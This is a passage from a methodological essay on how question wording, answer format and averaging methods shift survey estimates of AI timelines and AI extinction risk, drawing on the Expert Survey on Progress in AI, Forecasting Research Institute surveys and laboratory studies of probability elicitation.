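The questions asked before FAOL are a more serious problem. Respondents first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated when that would happen. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues sort these write-in answers into categories. The most common was "Computer and Mathematical", followed by the sciences, so it seems that AI researchers often expect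 jobs like their own to be among the last automated.

A respondent who has just given a distant date for the hardest occupation she can think of cannot sensibly give an earlier date for all occupations. The HLMI question covers the same hard cases, since "every task" includes them, but nothing on the page reminds respondents of them. The two groups may therefore have had different considerations in mind, as Karger's respondents did before and after they read about lightning. Researchers might have stable credences that they revise when they remember something they had overlooked, or they might build a number out of whatever they have just been thinking about. Asking about FAOL without the other occupations, or about HLMI after a list of difficult tasks, would show how much the reminders matter, but not which of these explanations is right.

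People may also understand the key words differently. While testing the questions, Grace's team got the impression that some people thought of physical work when they imagined automating an occupation, but not when they imagined automating a task. A researcher who pictures robots for occupations and software for tasks can consistently give two dates, because she is predicting two different events. Researchers could easily test this by mentioning plumbing and surgery in the HLMI question.

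A third way of asking gives some support to the earlier dates. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years in the combined HLMI forecast and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The support is limited because each projection covers one area of AI rather than all human work. The projections also assume a constant rate of progress, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

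The wording effect is larger than the format effect, but it is weaker evidence about credences because people may well have been giving estimates for different events.

### How the analysis changes the gaps

The survey's 2047 and 2116 come from a two-step calculation based on individual respondents' answers, and Adamczewski tested how much each step affects the dates.

The first step turns each person's three answers into a complete curve. Grace and colleagues used a gamma distribution, which has two parameters and so cannot generally pass through three points. Some fits are very poor: one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match all three answers exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

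The forecast depends heavily on the second step, combining the curves. Grace and colleagues took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski preferred the median, though he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. In the raw fixed-years answers, the mean probability of FAOL within 50 years was 25% and the median was 10%. Most people gave low numbers, and a minority who gave high ones pulled up the mean. As a result, the published forecast reaches a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, only 14 years after the survey, while the median respondent in either format put a 10% chance at least 40 years away.

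Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would be worse, because some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. One such answer in a hundred would add a million years to the mean. The actual mean number of years to a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000.

For later dates, few respondents gave probabilities close to either average. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 and found two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

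The choice of average also changes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Here are the years in which each forecast reaches a given probability, with the first two rows calculated by Adamczewski using the original method:

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HLMI, mean** | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| **FAOL, mean** | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| **Both together, median** | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His date for a 50% chance of FAOL is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is 20 years at the 20% level and more than 700 years at the 80% level, so the well-known figure of about 70 years depends on the probability level chosen. With raw medians from the fixed-probabilities format, that figure shrinks to 50 years.

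In the last column, combining the two sets of answers gives an 80% date of 2103, which is earlier than the date for either set alone. This happens because the combined date uses a median instead of a mean, not because any respondent became more optimistic. The median is unaffected by how extreme the most sceptical respondents are, while the mean cannot get near 80% until some of them assign higher probabilities.

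The format effect on HLMI is much less sensitive to these choices. The two formats give 17 and 34 years with fitted curves and mean probabilities, and 20 and 40 years with raw medians. This makes it the most robust framing effect in the survey, and it also has the fewest rival explanations.

### Pooling answers that disagree

Adamczewski recommends a single headline forecast that pools HLMI and FAOL with equal weight. In a footnote, he notes that purists might object because answers vary so much with the framing, and might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He calls this "a rather philosophical point" and asks the practical question of whether to combine the answers anyway.

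He thinks we should pool the HLMI and FAOL answers, because forecasts have to be combined to be useful and science routinely combines things that are only partly alike. He also accuses his opponents of inconsistency. Grace and colleagues report HLMI and FAOL separately but merge the two formats, and anyone who objects to pooling on principle would have to separate the formats too.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Keeping the two results separate had not made readers more careful.

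These are good reasons to publish a pooled forecast, but they don't show whether the purists are right, because two sets of numbers can be averaged even if nobody held a belief that corresponds to them. A policymaker who needs one date may reasonably use 2073, but it would be a mistake to assume that a typical AI researcher has that date in mind.

Pooling also makes it harder to see the kind of disagreement involved. In Adamczewski's combined forecast, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Some of that spread comes only from different people answering different questions. Much of it would remain without the framing effects, as the range from 4% to 75% within a single format and wording shows. "Undefined" is therefore too strong a description of the group, whose answers have a broad but recognisable distribution in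 each version of the survey. It might accurately describe individual researchers, but the survey data can't show whether it does.

### A percentage of what?

A 2025 dispute concerned a different survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by Karger's Forecasting Research Institute. The institute described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including a "rapid" one, and asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality. The average prediction was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability that the scenario would happen. After readers objected, the institute restored the original question's wording, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel.

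The two quantities are easy to confuse because they are sometimes equal. If everyone on the panel will agree in 2030 about which scenario came true, an expert who thinks the rapid one is 23% likely should expect, on average, 23% of the votes to go to it. But suppose she thinks it only 10% likely. She expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and 17% to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will judge the same events differently. Her expected share is then

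0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17 ≈ 0.23.

She would give the same answer as a colleague whose credence is more than twice hers. Her credence also differs from her prediction of the vote, but the two are consistent because they are answers to different questions.

Critics also alleged a framing effect, saying that the way the institute set up the scenarios had influenced the experts' answers. The surveys of AI researchers make this plausible, but the whole panel got the same version of the scenario question, so there is no second set of answers to compare.

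## Surveys that ask for the risk of catastrophe in different ways

The researchers who took the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave probabilities of disaster as well as dates. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw only one of them:

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
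|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second row is odd because the narrower question got a median twice as large as the broader one. Losing control of AI is only one way it could wipe people out, since someone in full control of a system could also use it to design a plague. The first question covers both cases, so its answer should be at least as high as the second's. The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, produced the same two medians. In 2023 the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

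Perhaps "inability to control" reminds people of a specific route to extinction, while "future AI advances" leaves them to think of one. The "inability to control" question is also ambiguous. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that humans fail to control advanced AI, and a 30% chance that such a failure would lead to extinction. The probability of both is 9%. A hurried reader could think the question assumes that humans have already lost control, and answer 30%. A few such readers would raise the group's figures without any of them holding an incoherent belief.

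A deadline can only lower the probability, and answers to the version with one were roughly consistent with this. Their mean was 1.8 points lower, though a difference that small could be chance. Either the researchers who expect a catastrophe mostly expect it within a century, or they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

Because people favor round numbers, a modest increase in the share of respondents who answer 10% or more can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across the three versions, that share ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, and the median reaches 10% once the share reaches half. The two medians are about 0.75 apart in log-odds. That is a little less than the effect of format on HLMI dates (about one unit) and a quarter of the gap between the median probabilities of HLMI and FAOL within 20 years (about three). The means of the two extinction questions are only 0.2 apart in log-odds.

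### Two answers from each researcher

Grace and colleagues also asked a more general question. They told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad outcome, with human extinction as its example, received a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

Most researchers gave two probabilities for roughly the same disaster. Grace and colleagues compare the groups' medians, find them similar and call the answers mostly consistent. They don't compare each person's two answers with each other, though that would be a better test.

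However, we can infer something about individuals from the means. Grace and colleagues assigned the extinction questions at random, so the 1,321 people who got the first version should have averaged about 9% on the general question, like everyone else. They averaged 16.2% on the extinction question. The difference between two averages is the average of the individual differences, so these researchers put the risk about 7 points higher, on average, when asked about extinction directly. At least some of them must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than they gave to all extremely bad outcomes together.

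That looks like a contradiction within one person, which the timeline data could never show. But the answers may be consistent. A researcher may think that AI could destroy humanity without ever reaching HLMI, or that permanent disempowerment would be bad but not extremely bad. The format may also affect the answers, since someone who gives extinction 50% enters only that number, while on the general question, giving one outcome 50% leaves only 50% for the other four. And a 7-point average difference could come from a minority of respondents with very large differences.

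In 2022, the mean answer to the general question was 14%, close to the 15.7% for extinction from AI advances, so most of the gap developed after that survey. A constant bias from the question format would not explain this change. The reason for it is unclear, and the 2022 groups were small.

Adamczewski worked from the researchers' individual answers about timelines. Someone could do the same for risk by correlating each person's two estimates and counting the people who gave a higher probability to extinction than to all extremely bad outcomes.

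### A 2% chance or 1 in 30 million

The much larger effect in the public's estimates appeared in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record on short-range questions) estimated and debated risks to humanity. For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

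In the follow-up that Karger described to 80,000 Hours, the same people saw ten example odds, starting with 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, and filled in the X in "1 in X". Besides the 1 in 30 million for AI, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times smaller than their first answer.

The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, from two-fifths in percentages to half in odds. We would expect this if the graduates had a rough idea of how AI compares with other threats but no idea how large the risks are in absolute terms. It is weak evidence for that, because a ratio of two medians need not match any individual's ratio, and a person inventing both numbers would also make the risk from AI smaller than the total.

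The median can also fall a long way even if some people's answers don't change. Suppose five people put the risk at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%. When asked in a different way, the first three say 1 in 30 million or less, and the other two still say 10% and 30%. The median has fallen at least 600,000-fold. The two people who didn't change their answers may have had firm credences while the others had none. We would need each person's pair of answers to tell whether something like this happened.

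### Odds or examples?

The institute changed two things at once. It replaced percentages with odds, and it added the examples. Here is what the two surveys measured for AI:

| | No examples | Ten example odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 2% | ? |
| **1 in X** | ? | 1 in 30 million |

Filling in the empty cells would separate the two changes. Researchers would assign people at random to the four combinations and convert their answers to log-odds. The difference down the first column would be the effect of the odds format alone, and the difference across the first row would be the effect of the examples alone. If these two effects don't add up to the full drop of about 13.3 units, the rest comes from using them together. Using new participants would also remove a third change, since everyone who saw the examples had already answered once. Someone asked the same question again, now with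 a list of tiny probabilities, might reasonably conclude that the researchers thought her first answer was too high.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed two variations. One keeps the rare events but writes them as percentages, so that death by lightning becomes 0.0003%. The other keeps the "1 in X" format but lists only fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the format itself produces tiny probabilities, people shown the common events should still give odds of one in millions. If they are copying the scale of the list, they should give much higher probabilities.

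Until someone runs these versions, there are two readings of the result. One is that the percentage scale inflates small risks. People mostly see percentages in contexts like elections, where the interesting values lie between 5% and 95%, and odds in contexts like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but very unlikely" may write 2% on a form that asks for a percentage and 1 in several million on a form that asks for odds. One reader remarked that 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high, although they are the same number.

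Karger tells a story about Lina Khan that fits this reading. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, a *New York Times* interviewer wanted her probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk. The interviewer suggested zero. Not zero, Khan replied, in Karger's paraphrase, but maybe 15%. (A one in seven chance of extinction would be an unusual thing to be optimistic about.)

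On the other reading, the examples lower people's answers, as they seem to have done for those who chose the lowest number on the institute's shortened list. This effect is not necessarily a distortion, because if people learned something from the examples, their second answers would be better than their first.

The answer scale and the comparison risks probably both affect people's estimates. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015), Persoskie and Downs separated the two effects for ordinary hazards and found that the scale strongly affected estimates whether or not people saw comparison risks. The comparisons mainly reduced gross overestimates of rare events and had less effect on estimates of common ones, which suggests that they do more than lower every answer. However, neither of the scales described there, "1 in x" and "x in 100,000",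 was a percentage, and nobody knows whether extinction from AI counts as a rare event.

The institute's research plans in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* included finding better ways to elicit low probabilities. By September 2024 it had begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. Karger said that some methods were producing more accurate forecasts, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not hold up. The institute does not seem to have published the findings.

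His plan is to find out which format works best on questions with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, and then use it to ask about extinction. This would improve on the timeline surveys, where researchers can't yet tell which format is biased. The last step is doubtful, though, because someone who overestimates the risk of lightning has misjudged a frequency and can be corrected with a list of other frequencies, while no such list exists for AI. If she concludes from the examples that dramatic ways to die are rare, she will lower her estimate for any dramatic event, including one that is likely.

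### Whether expertise protects

As of the September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the odds and examples on experts or superforecasters. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and both groups answered without the list of rare events.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought experts and superforecasters were less vulnerable than the public, because most of the experts had already formed considered views, which the question would influence less, and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than even educated members of the public. The reader who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that this left open how much less vulnerable they are. If the public's estimates drop by six orders of magnitude, superforecasters' could drop by three and experts'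 by four, and the employee would still be right.

With those hypothetical drops, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 (divided by 1,000) and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000 (divided by 10,000). The eightfold gap between the groups, one of the tournament's main findings, would disappear, and the experts' estimate would be slightly lower than the superforecasters'. A format effect that differs between groups can therefore create or hide a disagreement as well as shift everyone's estimate.

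The argument from considered views is good evidence that experts would be consistent, but weaker evidence that their numbers are free of format bias. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, where AI risk is a familiar topic. Suppose one of them settled on 10% years ago, after hearing other people's percentages. When a survey asks her for odds, she remembers her figure and writes 1 in 10. Her answers match, but the percentage scale may have inflated her original figure, and asking her in a new format can't correct that.

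Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. They might also differ in how they use percentages, so that one person gives 5% for anything they consider unlikely and another gives 0.01%. If beliefs about fragility explain the pattern, people should keep their places in the ranking of estimates when they switch from percentages to odds, but if habits with percentages explain it, they often shouldn't.

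Grace and colleagues think an effect like the one in the public survey might apply to AI researchers to some extent, though expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. They also argue that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further examples would be unlikely to lower their estimates radically.

The evidence that thinking more about AI risk raises people's estimates of it is shaky. Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that 71% of the researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But they also report a median of 5% for researchers who had thought more, and if both figures describe the same people, at least one must be wrong. The difference is smaller on the extinction questions, where the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among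 those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about the subject a lot because they are already worried.

AI researchers did not resist format effects when answering the timeline questions, which are the best available check on whether they do. A shift of the same size would turn a 5% risk of extinction into about 2%, a modest change for this subject. But the timeline questions involved probabilities like 30% and 50%, which are easy to express as percentages. Extinction could be a harder case, because the possible answers include numbers that people almost never write down.

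### What "p(doom)" leaves open

People who argue about AI risk in public often ask a shorter question than any of these surveys do. They ask for a person's *p(doom)*, the probability she assigns to AI leading to catastrophe. The term has no standard definition, so two people with the same beliefs can give very different numbers.

A later project by Karger's institute shows how large the difference can be. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Karger gives these figures:

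| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| **Extinction from AI by 2100** | 25% | 0.1% |
| **A wider set of AI disasters within 1,000 years** | 40% | 30% |

The wider set included extinction, as well as cases in which AI at least halved the human population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The groups' estimates differ by a factor of 250 on the first question and 1.3 on the second. A sceptic could honestly give either 0.1% or 30% as her p(doom) without any framing effect, because the two figures are estimates for different events.

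Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. That may be right, but the second question changed both the deadline and the definition of disaster, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The Expert Survey, which changed only the deadline, found almost no difference. Both results can reflect what people believe only if the Expert Survey's respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century.

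Some people also give p(doom) on the assumption that powerful AI gets built, and others don't. This would hardly matter in Karger's two groups, which gave 88% and 90% chances that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If extinction requires such systems, assuming that they arrive raises the concerned group's estimate only from 25% to about 28%. But someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of building them and a 25% chance of disaster if we do could report either 25% or 5%.

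The answer options can influence responses even when the question is carefully defined. One online survey about existential catastrophe from AI "at any point in time" had 33 multiple-choice options, from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%. A critic objected that this makes low answers look more normal. The middle option was 20%, so a group choosing at random would have had a median of about 20%. Probabilities near 0% and near 100% both need finer steps. At the low end, 0.001% and 1% are very different risks, and at the high end, somebody who thought catastrophe was 99.9% likely had to choose between 95% and 100%.

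Estimates can also depend on who is listening. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* described unintentionally giving lower probabilities of transformative AI within ten years to people who might be put off by high ones, and noticing only after two such conversations that the numbers were "uncharacteristically low for me". This is a single anecdote about timelines, but it fits biased reporting better than construction from nothing, because people can recognise an answer as uncharacteristic only by comparing it with a view they usually hold.

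## Laboratory comparisons of answer formats

Nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so researchers can't use surveys about it to distinguish people who know nothing from people who know something and express it badly. Questions with known answers are more useful for this. If answers also vary widely with the format on subjects that people plainly know something about, such variation alone doesn't show that people had nothing in mind.

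### Death rates asked four ways

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people how deadly 20 conditions are, from dental problems to cancer. Each person saw one of four versions of the questions. For influenza, they were roughly these:

- Of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
- Last year 80 million people had influenza. How many died of it?
- For each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
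- In a normal year 5,000 people die of influenza. How many have it and survive?

Any of these answers can be converted into a death rate. Someone who says that 999 people survive for each one who dies is committed to 1 death in 1,000, or 100 in 100,000. Here are the typical answers (geometric means) for four of the conditions, as deaths per 100,000 people affected:

| | Official rate | Death rate | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors |
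|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influenza** | 6 | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 |
| **Diabetes** | 800 | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 |
| **Heart attacks** | 16,250 | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 |
| **Cancer** | 37,500 | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 |

People seem to think diabetes is either seven times as deadly as it is or one-fifteenth as deadly, depending on the question. The gap is about 4.7 units of log-odds, compared with about one for the dates AI researchers gave for HLMI.

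The ranking of the conditions was much more consistent across formats. Rank correlations between pairs of formats ranged from .72 to .83, and each format's ranking correlated with the official one at .82 or more. Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that people have an "articulated core of beliefs" about lethality.

This was a fairly easy test, since the official rate for cancer is 37,500 times the rate for dental problems. But averaging doesn't fully explain the agreement, because individuals in three of the four groups also ranked the conditions similarly, with a coefficient of agreement between .62 and .67. People ranking at random would not have agreed with each other. In the fourth group, which estimated survivors per death, the coefficient was only .34.

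The diseases kept their ranking across answer formats. Each participant answered in only one format, so the experiment can't show whether the people who gave higher estimates than others in one format would also have done so in another.

No simple bias explains the pattern. The two groups that estimated survivors made opposite errors, so it isn't enough to suppose that thinking about survivors makes a disease seem less deadly. For heart attacks, the typical answer in the survivors-per-death group implies about 760 survivors for each death, when the official figure is about 5, while the group that estimated the total number of survivors overestimated how deadly heart attacks are. Difficulty with large numbers doesn't explain the pattern either, because groups that had to produce numbers of similar size erred in different directions.

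Fischhoff and MacGregor considered two broader explanations. People may have one body of knowledge about each disease and make mistakes when they translate it into the requested format. Or they may know somewhat different things about deaths and about survivors, and connect the two only loosely. Fischhoff and MacGregor doubted that anyone could determine which explanation is right for knowledge picked up in ordinary life. Under either explanation, the respondents knew something but did not need to have a death rate ready.

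In a second experiment, people made their estimates, saw the correct answers and tried to recall them about an hour later. The survivors-per-death group was again the worst at estimating, typically wrong by a factor of 10.5. When recalling the answers, it was typically wrong by a factor of only 2.6, about the same as the other groups. So people can learn well in a format they estimate badly in, and a poor estimate in a format is weak evidence that they can't think in it.

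### Psychiatric patients and one's own lifespan

Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, found a similar mixture of knowledge and error when people judged how often various causes kill. The answers formed a consistent scale, but people overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones.

Slovic drew a stronger conclusion from his work with John Monahan on violence by psychiatric patients. In *Probability, danger, and coercion*, they compared response scales, including one that offered more small probabilities. Participants' judgments of the probability of violence depended strongly on the scale, and forensic clinicians later showed the same pattern. Slovic and Monahan took this to suggest that people had no consistent, quantitative probability in their minds.

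They may well be right about that, but the death-rate study shows that it rules out little. A clinician with no number in mind could still know which of two patients is more dangerous. The result also gives us less reason to expect expertise to protect AI researchers from format effects, because the clinicians were judging the kind of case they see at work.

Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013), in *Life expectancy as a constructed belief*, asked some people for their chance of living to various ages and others for their chance of dying by those ages. The two chances must add up to 100%, so either answer implies the other. Yet in three studies with 2,300 respondents, estimated life expectancies were between 7.4 and 9.2 years longer when the question was about living.

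A later study, *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, found that this effect reverses when the answer format changes. The "die by" wording shortened people's estimates of their life expectancy by six years when they gave a series of probabilities, but lengthened them by three years when they named an age. A survey of 2,000 Britons confirmed the direction of the second result.

The simple measurement model treats a report as a credence plus a format bias plus noise. To describe this result, it needs a separate bias for every combination of wording and format, not just one for each. A model with that much freedom can fit almost any set of averages, so a good fit would be poor evidence that people have the credences it assumes. Both teams of researchers conclude that people construct these beliefs. Even so, people probably use the relevant knowledge they have, such as their age and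 health.

### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

Both formats from the AI timeline surveys have close laboratory counterparts. The fixed-years format is an example of asking about fixed values, and psychologists call the fixed-probabilities format the quantile format.

In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared asking people for values at fixed probabilities, shown on a probability wheel, with asking for probabilities at fixed values. Fixed values had a slight but consistent advantage. People's estimates were more accurate, more precise and more often in a logical order. The method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

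Zhu and colleagues, who swapped the formats between surveys, recommend the opposite. They scored each person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys. The correlation between the two scores was .26 in the fixed-value format and .58 in the quantile format.

These correlations are between accuracy scores, so they don't show that beliefs are more stable in the quantile format. Someone can be equally accurate on two occasions with completely different forecasts. And because the formats were swapped, the two scores compared within a format came from different sets of questions.

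Much of the difference between .26 and .58 also seems to come from noise in the scores. Each set contained only six questions. Cronbach's alpha measures how well a person's scores on such a set hang together, and across the sets and surveys it averaged about .36 for fixed values and .67 for quantiles. Noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the scores:

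- Fixed values: .26 / .36 ≈ .72
- Quantiles: .58 / .67 ≈ .87

These corrected figures are rough, since alpha for fixed values ranged from .06 to .56, but they are much closer together than the originals.

Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest two sources of the noise, neither of which has anything to do with whether people have credences. When a quantity turns out about as expected, good and bad forecasters get similar scores on fixed-value forecasts, so it is hard to tell them apart. When the quantity turns out very different from what was expected, a poor forecaster who gave an extreme probability may get a perfect score by luck.

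The quantile format also confused more people. Participants had to state the values that a quantity had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding, so their answers should have risen from one line to the next. Some participants gave answers that fell instead, and others gave answers that rose and then fell like a bell curve. The AI researchers whose probabilities fell over time made a comparable mistake in the other format.

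Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found a way to ask for quantiles without mentioning probability. They told participants what each error would cost. If guessing a unit too low costs *a* and guessing a unit too high costs *b*, the best guess is the value that the truth has a probability of

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

of falling below. When guessing too low is three times as costly, for example, people should name a value that they think is 75% likely to be high enough.

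Eyting and Schmidt asked 282 participants to predict five quantities, including the total of ten dice and the temperature in Frankfurt on a past date. Some made three predictions with different penalties for error, while others assigned probabilities to four ranges. People who used the ranges were overconfident in eight of fifteen comparisons, while those who made predictions were overconfident in none. But the predictions were sometimes centred in the wrong place, and people with little information did better with the ranges. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that the boundaries of the ranges acted as anchors. Because the boundaries divided the possible values into four equal parts, anchoring on them would help people with no idea of the answer but could mislead people who knew more.

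Fixed values performed better in one comparison, quantiles did in another, and the result of the third depended on what people already knew. AI Impacts can't use these comparisons to decide which of its two dates for HLMI to believe.

### A few examples from memory

People can give different answers in different formats even if they process what they remember without bias. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) use a question about the population of Burma to explain how.

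On their *naive sampling model*, a woman who doesn't know the population thinks of a few similar countries and treats them as representative. Suppose she remembers four Asian countries with populations of 10, 30, 50 and 130 million. Asked for the probability that Burma has between 25 and 70 million people, she counts the examples in that range and divides by the total:

*P* = *m* / *n* = 2/4 = 50%.

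If she is instead asked for a range that she is 50% sure of, she takes the middle half of her sample. Interpolating between the examples gives 25 to 70 million, which matches her other answer.

But a sample of four countries tends to miss a continent's extreme values, and its middle may differ from the continent's. Hansson and colleagues calculate that a 50% range based on four examples will contain the true value only about 34% of the time, if the quantity is normally distributed. Estimating the probability that a given range contains the true value is much safer. Another person who judges the same range against four examples of her own will be right on average, because the share of a random sample that falls in a range is an unbiased estimate of the true share.

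The arithmetic is easiest for ranges that people say they are 100% sure of. Suppose someone recalls *n* examples and gives a range from the smallest to the largest. If the true value is like one more random draw, it is equally likely to take any position among the *n* + 1 values. It falls outside the range if it is the smallest or the largest of them, so the chance that the range contains it is

1 − 2/(*n* + 1) = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

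With three examples the chance is 50%, and Hansson and colleagues found the same figure when they simulated the model with real populations. In earlier experiments, people's 100% ranges often contained the truth only about 40% of the time, a rate the formula gives for between two and three examples.

To test the model, Hansson and colleagues had 20 students produce ranges for the populations of countries. Another 20 estimated the probability that each range contained the true population, and then produced their own ranges for the same countries. The second group was significantly more overconfident when producing ranges than when judging them, so this format effect occurs within the same people. They were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points when judging ranges, although the model predicted almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that this may be because the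 two groups thought of some of the same countries. If everyone thought of exactly the same countries, the model would predict no format effect.

Under the model, people remember examples and don't store a probability. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) tested this against the alternative that people store a summary of the whole distribution. In four experiments, small samples drawn from memory after the question explained the answers better than a stored summary did. Participants sometimes guessed values that, as probing showed, they knew to be the least likely. They would be unlikely to do that if they were reading their answers off a belief about the distribution.

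In a report on the project, Juslin describes how people who receive no feedback use their existing beliefs to fill in the likely outcome, then store it in memory. A forecaster who never learns whether she was right could therefore grow more confident because of outcomes she filled in herself.

Naive sampling doesn't explain every effect of format. It predicts that people will be more overconfident when they supply the values. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) explains a large body of results this way, but Eyting and Schmidt found the reverse. However, their participants never had to produce a range with a stated probability, and could work out some answers, such as the likely total of ten dice, without remembering examples. The model also predicts that ranges will be too narrow, but not that their midpoints will shift in a particular direction, so it can't easily explain why AI researchers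 gave earlier 50% dates in the fixed-probabilities format. Nor is it obvious what the researchers would sample, since HLMI has never arrived.

### Naming the parts of an event

*Support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed, holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

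*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

The important assumption is that describing an event in more detail can increase its support. If A consists of A₁ and A₂, then

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂).

Suppose a man estimates the chance that a stranger's death was accidental. "An accident" has a support of 2 for him and "some other cause" has 8, so he says 2/10, or 20%. If someone instead asks about "a traffic accident, a fall, a drowning or some other accident," these have supports of 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3, and his answer rises to 3/11, or 27%. The event is the same, but the longer description reminds him of more ways it could happen.

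Having AI researchers consider occupations before the FAOL question may have worked the same way, by unpacking how full automation could be delayed.

Something similar happens when people choose between gambles and are shown all the probabilities, so ignorance of the probabilities can't be the reason. *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (2024) describes one account of these choices, in which splitting an outcome into two identical outcomes increases the total weight that people give it. A gamble can therefore become more attractive when its best outcome is listed twice, with the probability divided between the listings.

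Different ways of asking can also lead to the same mistake. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked about events that required three independent things to happen. The three together can't be more likely than the least likely one, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently respected that rule, however he asked the question. Procedure invariance therefore doesn't guarantee a coherent credence, since a forecaster could give matching answers in every format and still overestimate any scenario with several steps.

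### Equal shares for every box

When people divide 100% among a list of categories, their answers tend to drift towards an equal share for each one. This is called *partition dependence*, because the result depends on how someone has partitioned the possibilities. A simple formula for it is

reported probability = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × *k*/*n*,

where *p* is the person's own probability for an event, *n* is the number of categories on the form, *k* is the number of them that make up the event, and *w* is the weight she gives to equal shares.

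One of the questions from Zhu and colleagues asked for the dollar's price in rubles, with five categories: below 80, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. Imagine a woman who thinks there is a 30% chance that the price will be at least 90, and who gives equal shares a weight of a quarter. Two of the five categories are at or above 90, so she reports

0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 40% = 32.5%.

Now suppose the form had one category below 90 and four above it. Equal shares would give those four 80%, and she would report

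0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 80% = 42.5%.

Her belief hasn't changed, but her answer has risen by 10 percentage points.

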